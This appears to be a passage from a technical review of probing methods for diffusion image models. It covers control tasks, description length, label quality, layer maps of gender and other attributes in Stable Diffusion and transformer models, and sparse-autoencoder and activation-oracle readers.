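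Prompts do recur in a layer map, so two controls from *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) would fit. That study probes a language model at successive positions in a chain of reasoning, where success is more common at some positions than at others. One control gives all the activations from a position the same random label, so a probe can predict the label only by identifying the position. The other shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. The second control would be a good test for a gender map if the labels were shuffled within each prompt instead. In the earlier example of two prompts that yield 80% and 40% men, this shuffling keeps those proportions, so the control probe can still reach 70%. Only accuracy above 70% would then count as evidence about individual runs.

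The first control, with one random label per prompt, is harder to interpret. A layer that makes the prompt easy to identify would look unselective even if it also separated men from women within each prompt. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) had a similar problem. Its new probe reached 74.5% on Hewitt and Liang's control task, which made it appear the least selective probe tested, but the study's other experiments suggested the opposite. A high control score proves that a shortcut exists, but the probe for the real task may not have used it.

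### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of how much effort good accuracy takes. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and Alice also has the labels and wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. With a probe that gives probability $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ to the correct label, the labels cost

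$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

bits. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident mistake costs a lot. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the total has to include the cost of conveying it. One method, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly. The other, the online code, avoids sending them. Alice sends the first few labels without compression, both sides train the same probe on those, Alice uses it to compress the next block, and they retrain on everything sent so far. If a layer represents the attribute clearly, the probe becomes good after a few blocks and the total stays short.

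For 3,000 images and two options, sending the labels without compression takes 3,000 bits. If 90% of the images show men, a code based on that proportion alone needs only about 1,407 bits (0.469 per image), so a layer provides evidence about individual runs only if its code is shorter than that. This comparison accounts for imbalance, which plain accuracy does not. In *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a probe on a vision-language model chose the right answer out of four 66% of the time, but its probabilities were so poor that its average log loss per held-out label was 1.307, slightly above the 1.267 that the answers' overall frequencies would give.

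In Voita and Titov's experiments, description length showed a difference between real and control tasks that accuracy did not. At ELMo's lowest layer, which represents words without context, their probe was more accurate on the control task (96.3%) than on the real one (93.7%), but the control labels took 267 kilobits to send and the real ones 163. Description length also ranked layers more consistently. With one random seed for the probe's training, layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2 (97.48% versus 97.31%), but with another it had lower accuracy (97.38% versus 97.48%). The two layers' description lengths stayed well apart across seeds. Logistic regression has a single best fit, so the seed matters less for a layer map, but the random split into training and test images could also change the order of layers with similar scores.

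Computing the online code would add little work. Voita and Titov retrain the probe on ten subsets, which roughly double in size from 0.1% of the data to 50% and together add up to about one full dataset. If fitting time is proportional to the number of images, the ten extra fits take about as long as the original one. With only 3,000 images, the first subset would contain three, so it would make sense to start with a larger one.

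### What diffusion studies report

Zaleska and colleagues report held-out accuracy for each layer, but no control task, selectivity, description length, balanced accuracy or AUC. Other diffusion studies train similar classifiers for a different purpose. For example, *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses its classifier as a tool to find which internal features push an image towards one gender, and does not treat the classifier's accuracy as the result.

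Belinkov recommends comparing a probe's score with a lower and an upper bound. One common lower bound is the score of a probe trained on a network with random weights. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) used this baseline on Stable Diffusion in *Beyond Surface Statistics*. They generated 1,000 images and, after discarding unsuitable ones, used 246 for training and 371 for testing. They trained linear probes on self-attention outputs to predict which pixels belong to the main object and each pixel's depth. They scored the main-object predictions with the Dice coefficient, which is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that don't overlap. At the last step the probes averaged 0.85, against at most 0.30 with a randomised network. The depth error was 0.47, against at least 0.95 with a randomised network.

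They also trained probes on the autoencoder's self-attention layer, which sees the latent without going through the denoiser. At the last step, these probes reached a Dice score of 0.71, so much of a high score at a late step can come from the picture being almost finished. A gender map would benefit from the same comparison, with a probe on the latent itself at every step to show how much easier each layer makes gender to read.

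The upper bound on a probe's score is less informative here than in language research. Each label is defined as the outside classifier's answer for the finished image, so running that classifier again reproduces every label. A probe could in principle score 100% and still be wrong about many of the pictures if the classifier mislabeled them.

### What the labels measure

Suppose the outside classifier mislabels 5% of images at random. A probe that correctly identified what every image shows would match the labels only 95% of the time, and no layer could be expected to do much better. The cap on balanced accuracy is lower when one group is rare. With 540 men and 60 women, a 5% error rate in each group mislabels 27 men as women and 3 women as men. A perfect probe would then match 513 of the 516 images labelled "man" but only 57 of the 84 labelled "woman", for a balanced accuracy of 84%.

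Systematic errors differ because a probe can learn to repeat them. If the classifier tends to label long-haired men as women, for example, the probe can predict those mistakes from hair length. The score may then exceed 95%, and the map shows where hair length is easy to read.

Even when every label is correct, a probe can also score well on gender by detecting only long hair. If 85% of the women in the images have long hair and 20% of the men do, such a probe gets a balanced accuracy of 82.5%. Clothing offers similar cues. *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models* (2023) measures how often items such as shirts and dresses appear when a prompt names a woman or a man. A generated person has no gender apart from how the picture looks, and hair and clothes are part of that look, so these cues are not necessarily all confounds. To check whether a layer represents more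 than hair, a researcher can test the probe separately on long-haired and short-haired people.

A gender probe may also rely on the background, which is a less desirable cue. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) turned Stable Diffusion 2 into an image classifier by choosing the candidate prompt that gave the smallest error in predicting noise. Altering the backgrounds of photographs reduced its accuracy far more than that of a conventional image-text model. A linear probe reads the denoiser differently, but this result is a reason to check whether a gender probe still works when it averages only over positions on the person.

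The categories come from the classifier. Zaleska and colleagues use FairFace, a widely used face classifier, to distinguish two genders and four race groups (white, black, Asian and Indian). They state that "Asian" combines East and Southeast Asian, but not where they put faces that FairFace would label Middle Eastern or Latino Hispanic. The race classifier in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) groups both with white, so "white against black" may not be the same comparison in different studies. That paper's gender classifier was trained on celebrity photographs with binary labels, so it forces an androgynous face into one group or the other. A high score means that the activations predict these categories, but it isn't evidence that people, or even pictures of people, divide up that way.

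Some groups fall outside the categories. *Probing intrinsic bias* (Neurocomputing, 2026) tested FairFace on Native American faces generated by SDXL. FairFace failed to detect 69% of them and misclassified many of the rest. In a probing study, undetected faces would drop out of the data, so the map would describe only the faces the classifier could detect.

The same study also compares the model's own attention features. It generates images with varying attributes in SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measures how similar their intermediate features are at different layers and steps. At certain layers and steps, the similarity trends correlate with the categories of external classifiers, and the study proposes using these trends for attributes that the classifiers handle badly. This method doesn't need a label for each finished image. But the correlation can only be checked where the classifiers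 work, so applying the method to Native American faces means assuming that the correlation holds for them too.

Two outcomes can also be easy to separate even when their average activations have a high cosine similarity. Suppose all activations share a component of length 10, and the two outcomes differ only in a second direction, with averages of +0.5 and −0.5. The cosine similarity between the two averages is 0.995, but if individual runs vary by only 0.1 in that direction, a linear probe separates the outcomes almost perfectly.

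### The argument from determinism

Even a flawless score on flawless labels leaves a problem of interpretation. With a deterministic sampler and a fixed prompt, the label is a function of the initial noise, so some reader could predict it perfectly before the first denoising step. Such a reader is easy to describe: it runs the sampler to the end and classifies the picture. The same holds at every later step, because the rest of the run turns the current latent $z_t$ into the finished image. In terms of mutual information $I$, which measures how many bits one quantity reveals about another,

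$$I(y; H_{l,t}) \le I(y; z_t) = I(y; z_T)$$

for any layer $l$ and step $t$. The right-hand side is all the information there is about the label (0.469 bits per image with a split of nine to one). It doesn't grow during the run. When a probe's accuracy rises from 55% to 95%, the latent contains no more information about gender than before. The choice has become easier for a linear probe to read.

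*Bias at the End of the Score (2026)* describes a procedure that keeps a neutral prompt and adjusts only the initial noise until the picture shows a chosen race and gender. It uses CLIP to compare the picture with reference images and descriptions. Noise optimised this way may be unlike an ordinary random draw, so the procedure doesn't show which features of ordinary noise lead to which outcome.

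Information can be fully present and still be unreadable to a linear probe. Suppose, for example, that the picture shows a woman whenever two numbers in the initial noise have the same sign. A linear probe on the two numbers does no better than chance, because no straight line separates the cases. If some layer multiplies the numbers, a linear probe on its output scores 100%. One could reasonably say the network works out the answer at that layer, but a layer that computed the same product for a purpose that never affects gender in the picture would score just as high. Hewitt and Liang point out more generally that a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve their input completely. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) accordingly describes probes as measuring how easy a property is to decode.

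How easily a probe can decode an attribute still has some bearing on how the network works. Later layers begin by applying learned linear maps to their inputs, so the next layer can easily pick up what a linear probe can read. Belinkov's review reports mixed evidence on whether networks use this information. In one experiment, changing a language model's activations along a probe's gradients improved the model's performance on a test of subject-verb agreement. In another, removing properties that probes could read well did not necessarily do much harm to the model's predictions. Probe scores alone therefore can't support Zaleska and colleagues' claim that self-attention is the "true locus" of implicit decisions, which has to rest on their steering experiments.

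The argument from determinism applies only to the whole latent. A layer map uses one layer's output averaged over positions, and that average can lose information and regain it at a later step. The argument also fails for samplers that add fresh noise at every step, because each draw can add new information about gender. With these samplers, a rising score can reflect both new information and existing information becoming easier to read.

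## Which layers separate the options

Before anyone had fully mapped attributes such as gender across the layers of a U-Net, researchers who wanted to read or change them mostly worked in the mid-block, the network's narrowest part. *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2023) started this practice. Zaleska and colleagues summarise it as showing that the mid-block can supply semantic representations. Yamamoto and colleagues add that the directions found there stay consistent across denoising steps, so a vector that changes an attribute at one step does much the same at another.

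Parihar, Bhat and colleagues then trained an attribute classifier on mid-block activations and used it to guide generation towards balanced outcomes. Shi and colleagues used a single consumer graphics card to train linear classifiers of the same type for two genders, three age groups and four race groups. They report high accuracy for all three attributes in both Stable Diffusion and P2, another diffusion model. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* added mid-block gender classifiers for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 have no mid-block, so that study used the middle transformer block instead and averaged over the image tokens only.

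Each study read only one place in the network, so these classifiers show that the middle separates the options well, but not that it does so better than other layers. For transformers, choosing the middle also relies on an analogy to U-Nets, since transformer blocks don't narrow in the middle. FLUX.1 has 19 dual-stream blocks followed by 38 single-stream blocks, according to *DifFRACT* (2026), so its middle block is just the 29th of 57.

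### Depth and foreground

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg compared layers in the 2023 study whose random-network baseline was described earlier. They trained a separate probe for each of the 16 self-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 at each of 15 denoising steps. Each image had its own initial noise and its own prompt, taken from a public collection of captioned pictures. An existing vision model, TRACER, marked the main object in each finished image, and another, MiDaS, estimated the relative depth of every pixel. The diffusion model had not been trained on depth information.

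Each of their probes applies the same weights to the activation vector at every position, instead of averaging over positions. This produces a coarse map of the scene, which the probe enlarges to the size of the picture. The probe therefore has to get the layout right as well as the content.

Self-attention layers on the up side of the U-Net did better than those on the down side in the early steps. Convolutional layers, which combine each position only with its immediate neighbours, were generally weaker than self-attention layers and began to improve only where the grid had shrunk to 8 by 8. A 3-by-3 filter covers 14% of that grid, but only 0.2% of a 64-by-64 grid. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg take this to mean that encoding depth requires access to the whole image.

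The probes found the main object by the second step, when a decoded image still looked like noise. At step 5 they reached a Dice score of 0.84, while the probes on the autoencoder reached only 0.15. So the denoiser makes the layout much easier for a probe to read.

To test whether the model uses the information the probe decodes, the researchers tried to move objects in the generated pictures. They shifted the main object's mask by 90 to 120 pixels both vertically and horizontally, in a picture 512 pixels wide. Then, during the first five denoising steps, they adjusted the activations of the self-attention layers in the model's upsampling half, following the probe's gradient until its output matched the shifted mask. They did not change the prompt or the initial noise. Five random shifts for each of the 371 test images gave 1,855 new pictures. The median overlap between the shifted mask and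 the object in the new picture was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original pictures, where a large object still covers much of the same area as its shifted mask.

In the depth experiment, editing all the self-attention layers at the first three steps reduced the median error against the shifted depth map from 1.02 to 0.63. Both experiments show that these layers together can control the layout of the scene, but not which layer matters most, because the edits covered many layers at once.

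A prompt seldom states where in the frame an object stands, so its position is usually an implicit choice in the sense used here. The match is imperfect, though, because when every image has a different prompt, a probe could learn part of the layout from the subject. Landscapes and portraits, for example, typically have different layouts.

### Human ratings of objects

Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025), in *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*, predicted people's ratings of objects more accurately from the text encoder than from the U-Net. People had rated 1,000 nouns for concrete objects, such as "bear", from 1 to 5 on 229 questions, such as whether the object is dangerous or lightweight. The researchers generated 50 images with Stable Diffusion using each noun as the prompt. They then trained ridge regressions, which are linear regressions with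 a penalty on large weights, to predict the ratings from activations in the layers of the CLIP text encoder, the U-Net's mid-block, and the U-Net's final output. For the two U-Net locations, they repeated this at each of 50 denoising steps. They tested each regression on nouns it had not been trained on.

Nearly all the probes beat chance. Even on the finished latent, 99.74% passed a permutation test, which compares a probe's error with its error on shuffled ratings. The average error was lowest at CLIP's last layer, followed by the mid-block, where it hardly changed during the run. The error at the U-Net's output was higher than at the mid-block at every step, and it rose over the early steps before levelling off. Braunstein and colleagues conclude that the meaning comes from CLIP and that the diffusion process works as a "visual decoder".

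This result is weaker evidence about unstated attributes than it seems. All 50 images of a noun share one rating, and CLIP's output also depends only on the noun, so the regression treats any variation between the 50 runs as noise. The ranking would be much the same if the U-Net decided every visual detail by itself.

For example, people rate how red a car is in general, but a particular run may draw a blue one, and a probe that correctly detected the blue paint would lose accuracy. This may be why questions about physical appearance were harder to predict than questions such as "do you love it?". The difference surprised Braunstein and colleagues because the model generates images. The study provides little evidence about gender, because almost all the nouns got the same answer to "is it a specific gender?" and the CLIP probe for that question failed the permutation test in at least one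 round.

The more useful comparison is inside the U-Net, where the mid-block beat the output at every step. This fits the older view that the mid-block is a good place to read meaning. Braunstein and colleagues suspect that its advantage comes from the text features that enter the U-Net before it.

### The map of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Zaleska and colleagues made the comparison that the mid-block studies had left out, for attributes that the prompt doesn't mention and that vary between runs. Their gender probes were most accurate around the mid-block. They published the accuracies only as plots, but their supplement lists the layers they selected for each steering direction, all from six neighbouring self-attention layers. The table below compares these selections with the depth errors that Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg measured in the same six positions at the last denoising step. They used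 Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose self-attention layers have the same arrangement.

| Self-attention layer | Grid | Depth error | Selected for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last down block with attention, layer 1 | 16 × 16 | 0.559 | Indian |
| Last down block with attention, layer 2 | 16 × 16 | 0.519 | none |
| Mid-block | 8 × 8 | 0.594 | gender, age, black, Indian, Asian |
| First up block with attention, layer 1 | 16 × 16 | 0.474 | gender, age, Asian |
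| First up block with attention, layer 2 | 16 × 16 | 0.485 | gender, age, black, Asian |
| First up block with attention, layer 3 | 16 × 16 | 0.522 | gender, Indian |

The mid-block is the only layer selected for every attribute, so earlier researchers chose a good place to look. But for gender, the three self-attention layers in the next up block that has attention were also selected, and studies that read only the mid-block would have missed them.

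The mid-block is the worst of the six layers for depth. A depth probe must produce a value for each part of the picture, but each position in the mid-block covers 64 by 64 pixels. A gender probe on averaged activations produces one answer for the whole image, so it doesn't need a fine grid. A single ranking of layers for "visual information" would hide this difference.

The six layers are also the widest in the network, with 1,280 channels each, and they work on the smallest grids. None of the ten narrower layers was selected, so it is hard to tell whether these six do best because of their place in the computation, because 1,280 channels give a linear probe more features to use, or because averaging over only 64 or 256 positions loses less information. Testing on new images prevents a probe on a wide layer from scoring well by memorising, but a wide layer may still spread its information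 over more directions and make the options easier to separate.

The five 16 by 16 layers have the same width and grid, so comparing them gives a partial check on whether a layer's position matters. Three are in the up block and two in the down block. The gender selection includes all three from the up block and neither from the down block. Depth errors are also lower on average in the up block (0.494) than in the down block (0.539), though the best down-block layer is slightly better than the worst up-block one. Position therefore does seem to matter. A fuller check would reduce every layer to the same number of principal components before fitting the probes, so that a layer with 320 channels can be compared fairly with the others.

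The selection of a down-block layer for "Indian" may be unreliable. Zaleska and colleagues note that most of the generated people were classified as white, so the probe that separates white from Indian faces probably had few Indian faces to learn from. With few examples, the ranking of neighbouring layers can change by chance. The network may represent this distinction earlier than the others, but the selection should be repeated on new images before it is explained that way. The age selection has a different weakness, since some of the prompts used for it hinted at old age.

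### Larger models

In larger models, Zaleska and colleagues again kept a minority of the layers.

| Model | Choice | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | woman or man | 4 of 16 self-attention layers |
| SDXL | Barack Obama or another president | 20 of 70 self-attention layers |
| SDXL | pose of a dog | 10 layers |
| SANA | woman or man | 6 of 20 self-attention layers |
| FLUX.1 | woman or man | 10 of 57 blocks |

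The shares for people, which run from 18% to 30%, don't measure how much of each network is involved in implicit choices. The researchers decided how many layers to keep, and they give no accuracy threshold that a layer had to pass. If they had kept ten layers for the presidents instead of twenty, the choice would look twice as concentrated in the same network. The accuracy of the best layer left out would be more informative, because it would show whether accuracy drops sharply after the twentieth layer, which would suggest a real boundary, or declines gradually.

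The selected layers are named only for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so we don't know whether the best layers of SANA and FLUX.1 also lie near the middle of the stack. This matters for studies that read a transformer's middle block by analogy with the U-Net's mid-block. FLUX.1 would be hard to interpret in any case, because whole blocks normally output a running sum. Once gender is readable in that sum, accuracy would fall only if later blocks overwrote or obscured it. The scores would therefore tend to rise and level off, and the point where they start to rise would be more informative than the highest score.

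Other work from 2025 and 2026 compares the layers of open diffusion transformers but measures different things. *Seg4Diff* (2025) finds that the layers that best match words to regions of the picture are layer 9 in Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, and layers 12 and 17 in FLUX.1-dev. A layer that separates a person from the background may not help distinguish a woman from a man. Layer numbers are also hard to compare because Stable Diffusion 3.5 comes in more than one size. *DifFRACT* counts 24 blocks in the Medium version, whereas *TexTailor* (2026) analyses a version with 38, so layer 9 can be about a third of the way through one model and a quarter of the way through another.

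*Breaking the Lock-in* (2026) comes closer to studying implicit choices. It weakens one component of the activations in chosen blocks and observes how the images from a given seed change. Different blocks affected different attributes, but the pattern in Stable Diffusion 3.5 didn't hold in FLUX.1-dev, where the changes were most visible in texture and colour. *TexTailor*, which studies attributes that the prompt states, found instead that colour, shape and spatial relations had similar profiles across the blocks.

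The *FAIRFLOW* study by Chen and colleagues examines gender and race in FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 by replacing the output of one block at a time instead of training probes. Only a few blocks had much influence, and they were spread across the early, middle and late parts of the stack. According to Chen and colleagues, the early ones set up the structure of the image, the middle ones draw stereotyped content from the text, and the late ones consolidate that content through attention among image positions. This differs from the single peak in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The difference may come from the architectures or from the methods, and probing the layers of the same two transformers would help to decide which.

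One map also may not serve for every attribute, even within a single model. *Revelio* (2025) reports that what a layer captures changes irregularly with depth. Some layers represent coarse shape or local colour, others fine details such as an animal's breed, and others global properties such as camera angle and pose. On that evidence, a map for gender is a poor guide to where the network represents a dog's pose.

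### Self-attention against cross-attention

Zaleska and colleagues' main finding is that, with general prompts, probes after self-attention predicted gender substantially better than probes after cross-attention in the same U-Net. Both kinds of probe did best around the mid-block.

The researchers argue that when the prompt has no token for gender, the decision must come from the initial noise. The noise contains many independent hints, such as a pattern that could become long hair in one area and another that could become lipstick elsewhere. They propose that self-attention spreads and strengthens these hints until they form one consistent person, which settles the gender. Steering after self-attention also reduced the gender imbalance more than steering after cross-attention.

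The explanation is plausible, but the difference in probe accuracy is weaker support for it than it looks, and the attention formula shows why. Take a single prompt and a single attention head, one of the several attention operations that each layer runs in parallel. For position $p$ and text token $j$, let $\beta_{pj}$ be the attention weight, and let $u_j$ be the token's value vector after the layer's output matrix. The cross-attention output averaged over all $P$ positions, which is what the probe receives, is

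$$\bar c = \sum_j \bar\beta_j\, u_j, \qquad \bar\beta_j = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p \beta_{pj}.$$

Since the vectors $u_j$ are the same in every run, two runs can differ only in the average weights $\bar\beta_j$, which measure how much of the picture attends to each token. Suppose "person" has an average weight of 0.30 in runs that produce a woman and 0.28 in runs that produce a man, with the other 0.02 going to a single other token. The two outputs then differ by 0.02 times the difference between two fixed vectors.

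A probe can still detect such a difference if the weights vary little from run to run. The queries come from the image, so the attention weights on the words can differ slightly when the image is becoming one of a woman. But these averages most directly reflect layout, such as how much of the frame the person fills. Lower accuracy after cross-attention therefore partly results from how cross-attention works, and would appear even in a network where the prompt strongly influenced gender.

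The experiment used several general prompts, which favours cross-attention probes. Different wordings have different vectors $u_j$, so these probes can easily use the prompt's identity as a shortcut. Self-attention probes still outperformed them.

For self-attention, let $h_q$ be the image vector at position $q$, $\alpha_{pq}$ the weight that position $p$ gives to it, and $W$ the product of the layer's value and output matrices. The average output is

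$$\bar a = W \sum_q \bar\alpha_q\, h_q, \qquad \bar\alpha_q = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p \alpha_{pq}.$$

Here the vectors $h_q$ themselves change from run to run. If the incoming image vectors already differ between images of women and images of men, the output will usually differ too, regardless of the attention weights.

A self-attention layer in which every position attends only to itself moves no information between positions, while one in which every position attends equally to all positions mixes everything. In both cases $\bar\alpha_q = 1/P$, and the average output is $W$ times the average input, so a probe on averaged activations would get exactly the same score from either layer. Real layers lie somewhere between these extremes, and earlier mixing may have shaped the vectors they receive, but the probe's accuracy still can't show how much mixing a layer did or that self-attention joined the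 hairstyle to the lipstick.

A more direct test of the explanation would keep the positions separate, for example by training a probe on the vectors around the hair to predict whether the finished picture shows lipstick. If self-attention combines the hints, this probe should do better on the running sum after the layer than before it. A simpler check would compare the averaged output with the averaged input. If both separate women from men equally well, the layer has passed on a difference that was already there.

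Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg's comparison with convolutional layers gives the explanation fairer support. Convolutions also work on image vectors that change from run to run, so they don't have cross-attention's disadvantage, and self-attention still did better. However, that result is for depth and foreground, and the gender comparison covers only the two types of attention. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium would also be a good model to test. According to *DifFRACT*, its first 13 blocks have both joint attention and attention restricted to image tokens, so a researcher could compare the two within a block. The values change from run to run in both.

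Explicit prompts provide a natural control. If one group is generated from "photo of a man wearing casual clothes" and the other from "a headshot of a woman against a plain background", the text vectors differ between the groups, so the built-in limit on cross-attention disappears. Zaleska and colleagues plot probe accuracies for general and explicit prompts in two panels of one figure. In the caption, they describe self-attention in both panels as generally ahead, with a clear peak towards the mid-block. They don't say whether the gap between self-attention and cross-attention narrows with explicit prompts.

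If self-attention does lead by a similar amount in both panels, the limit on cross-attention's values can't be the whole cause of the gap, since that limit doesn't apply to explicit prompts. The gap also wouldn't be specific to implicit choices. It might only show that the developing picture is easiest to read from the image side of the network, whether or not the prompt named the attribute.

The human-ratings study has the opposite built-in advantage. Braunstein and colleagues predicted labels that depend only on the prompt, and the text encoder gave the best predictions. Zaleska and colleagues got the best predictions from the layers that process the image, but their labels vary mostly with the noise. Each result largely reflects the source of the variation in the labels, so they don't contradict each other, and neither settles how the text and the noise together determine the attributes.

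### What the text still contributes

A toy model shows how much of the prompt's effect a probe can miss. Suppose a run produces a man whenever $u + m$ is greater than zero, where $u$ comes from the noise and follows a standard normal distribution over runs, and $m$ comes from the prompt. With $m = 0$, half the runs produce men. With $m = 1.28$, 90% do, which is close to the imbalance in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The whole departure from an even split therefore comes from $m$. But $m$ is the same in every run of a single prompt, so a probe that reads it does no better than always guessing "man", while a probe that reads $u$ can be perfect.

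Cross-attention can serve as $m$ because its average output over all runs of a prompt is a constant push on the image. This complicates the conclusion of Zaleska and colleagues that implicit decisions "are not semantic choices governed by cross-attention". Their probes examine single runs, while debiasing methods try to change how often each option appears across runs.

There is good evidence that wording affects the proportions even when it doesn't mention the attribute. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tested four neutral phrases on GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini Flash 2.5 Image. In GPT Image 1.5, "a human being" and "an individual" each produced over 90% men, while "someone" produced 72.5% female-presenting people. The Gemini model produced under 15% men for all four phrases, so the effect of wording depends heavily on the model. Both systems are closed, and a company may rewrite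 the prompt before its image network receives it, so the difference between the results for "an individual" and "someone" could have arisen outside the network.

*LightFair* (2025) avoids that uncertainty because it works on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It reduces gender bias for prompts such as "doctor" by changing the text encoder and leaving the U-Net unchanged. In this model, the text reaches the U-Net only through the cross-attention layers, so any change the new encoder makes to the proportion of men and women must pass through those layers, whose probes scored lower.

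## Sparse-feature and natural-language readers of the same activations

A linear probe detects only the attribute it was trained on, which the researcher has to choose in advance. A probe trained on gender won't show whether the same activations also separate people in coats from people in shirts. Linear probes also miss whatever a layer encodes non-linearly, such as a choice that depends on whether two numbers have the same sign. Sparse autoencoders sort activations into features without using labels, so the researcher doesn't have to choose an attribute first. Language models trained to answer questions about activations can also detect non-linear encodings, but they take far more training, and their answers are harder to use as evidence about the denoiser.

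### Splitting activations into features

A single channel often responds to several unrelated things, so reading channels one at a time explains little. A sparse autoencoder instead approximates an activation vector $h$ as the sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Its encoder computes a score for every direction on the list and keeps only the $k$ largest, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from those:

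$$s = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,s + b$$

Training adjusts the two matrices and the offset $b$ to make $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2$ small. Each entry $s_i$ is a feature, and column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it contributes. Since only $k$ features can be active at once, training favours directions that capture something that recurs across images. One might correspond to a moustache and another to a tilted head. But training optimises only for accurate reconstruction, so features may not match anything people would recognise, and a researcher has to look at pictures to work out what each one means.

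Shi and colleagues' method, DiffLens, trains sparse autoencoders on activations from the mid-block. It learns 5,120 features from 100,000 generated faces for Stable Diffusion, and 4,096 features from 35,000 faces for P2, a model of celebrity faces that takes no text prompt. Each model's autoencoder is used for all the denoising steps. The researchers chose $k = 32$ after tests on P2, so at most 32 features describe any activation vector. Pictures that P2 generates from the rebuilt activations look almost identical to the originals, while those from Stable Diffusion lose some of their backgrounds.

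The linear heads mentioned earlier predict gender, age and race from these features. Each head also takes the denoising step as input and is trained on 1,000 images per class, so random guessing would score 50% for gender, 33% for age and 25% for race. Shi and colleagues plot the accuracies but don't list the values. Accuracy is high in both models and rises consistently as denoising approaches the clean image.

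P2's curves are better evidence about implicit choices than Stable Diffusion's. P2 takes no prompt, so its input doesn't specify gender, and FairFace labelled its finished images. For Stable Diffusion, the training prompts named the classes, as in "a male old Indian person", so those curves may partly reflect stated attributes.

To find which features matter for an attribute, DiffLens uses integrated gradients. With $F$ for a head's probability of, say, "female", and $s'$ for a baseline such as all zeros, feature $i$ receives the score

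$$S_i = (s_i - s_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(s' + \alpha(s - s')\big)}{\partial s_i}\,d\alpha.$$

For a two-way linear head with weights $w$ that reads the rebuilt vector, this simplifies to

$$S_i = C\,(s_i - s_i')\,(w \cdot d_i),$$

where $C$ is the same for every feature of a given image and step. A feature scores highly if it is far from its baseline and its direction lines up with the head's weights. So the score explains the head's prediction, which may differ from what determines gender in the finished picture. If the head relies on a cue that the denoiser ignores, the attribution will pick out that cue.

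Shi and colleagues therefore also changed the features during generation. They summed the scores over 1,000 images and all steps, then scaled the 30 highest-scoring features, which brought P2 close to an even split of men and women. Picking the most active features instead made the imbalance worse, so the head's weights help find features that affect the picture.

The features the researchers found include short hair and a moustache for gender, and a side pose that affects both gender and age. This partly addresses the earlier worry that a gender probe might only be detecting hair, since hair is one of several cues and DiffLens can change hair length or pose separately from gender. The researchers named the features by inspecting edited pictures, so other people might describe them differently. They also report that the features' directions are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine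 similarity of 0.04, but that doesn't prove that each direction has only one meaning.

### How much detail each layer represents

DiffLens reads only the mid-block, whereas *Revelio* trained sparse autoencoders on several parts of Stable Diffusion 1.5. It took photographs from standard datasets, added a little noise and passed them through the denoiser with an empty prompt. For each of the 1,000 most active features, it found the ten images that activated the feature most and computed the standard deviation of their class numbers. A low value suggests that the feature responds to one class. As a check, it asked the vision-language model GPT-4o whether the similarity among the top images was fine-grained or coarse.

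| Part of the U-Net | Spread, pet breeds | Spread, everyday objects | Pet features rated fine-grained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-block | 9.48 | 9.35 | 25% |
| First up block | 9.90 | 15.65 | 33% |
| Second up block | 8.59 | 21.33 | 47% |
| Third up block | 9.67 | 25.61 | 28% |

The mid-block's features match whole categories, such as elephants or sailing ships, better than those of any later block, but the second up block's are better for telling dog breeds apart.

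The spread is a crude measure because class numbers are only labels. A feature that responds to breeds 3 and 4 looks purer than one that responds to breeds 3 and 30. The pet dataset has 37 breeds, so ten images picked at random would have a spread of about 10, and even the best value, 8.59, is only modestly better.

*Revelio*'s supervised test gives a clearer result. A small convolutional network trained on the activations identified the breed with 88.6% accuracy from the second up block and 70.0% from the mid-block. That second up block, the first up block with attention, contains three of the four self-attention layers that Zaleska and colleagues selected for gender. Two very different methods therefore suggest looking just after the mid-block.

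In DiT, a diffusion transformer of similar size, the features with the lowest spread for pet breeds came from block 14, near the middle. The classifier reached 88.6% there and 87.5% at block 10, so the peak is broad. These results give some support to studies that chose a transformer's middle block by analogy with the U-Net. Some of the U-Net's features grouped images by composition, such as animals seen in profile, but *Revelio* found no similar features in DiT.

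These findings all concern photographs with very little added noise, so they show what each block represents when the picture is almost complete. The photograph already determines the breed, so the network does not choose one.

### Asking a language model about the activations

A sparse autoencoder produces numbers that someone has to interpret. Language-model researchers have tried training a second language model to take a network's activations as input and answer questions about them in words. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, for example, used such a reader to extract a secret word from a model trained to hint at the word without stating it.

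Yamamoto and colleagues built an activation oracle for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They generated one image for each of 500,000 prompts and recorded the image tokens after blocks 8, 14 and 20 of the model's 24, at steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28. The recordings are whole-block outputs, so they include the contributions of earlier blocks.

GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model, then wrote up to five questions and answers for each image. Two asked about the prompt's contents. The other three asked about details that the prompt left open, such as the colour of the letter drawn for "capital letter a". The model then tried to answer the image-specific questions without seeing the image or the prompt, and the researchers discarded those it could guess confidently. That left about 2.5 million question-answer pairs, of which 1.5 million were about unstated details.

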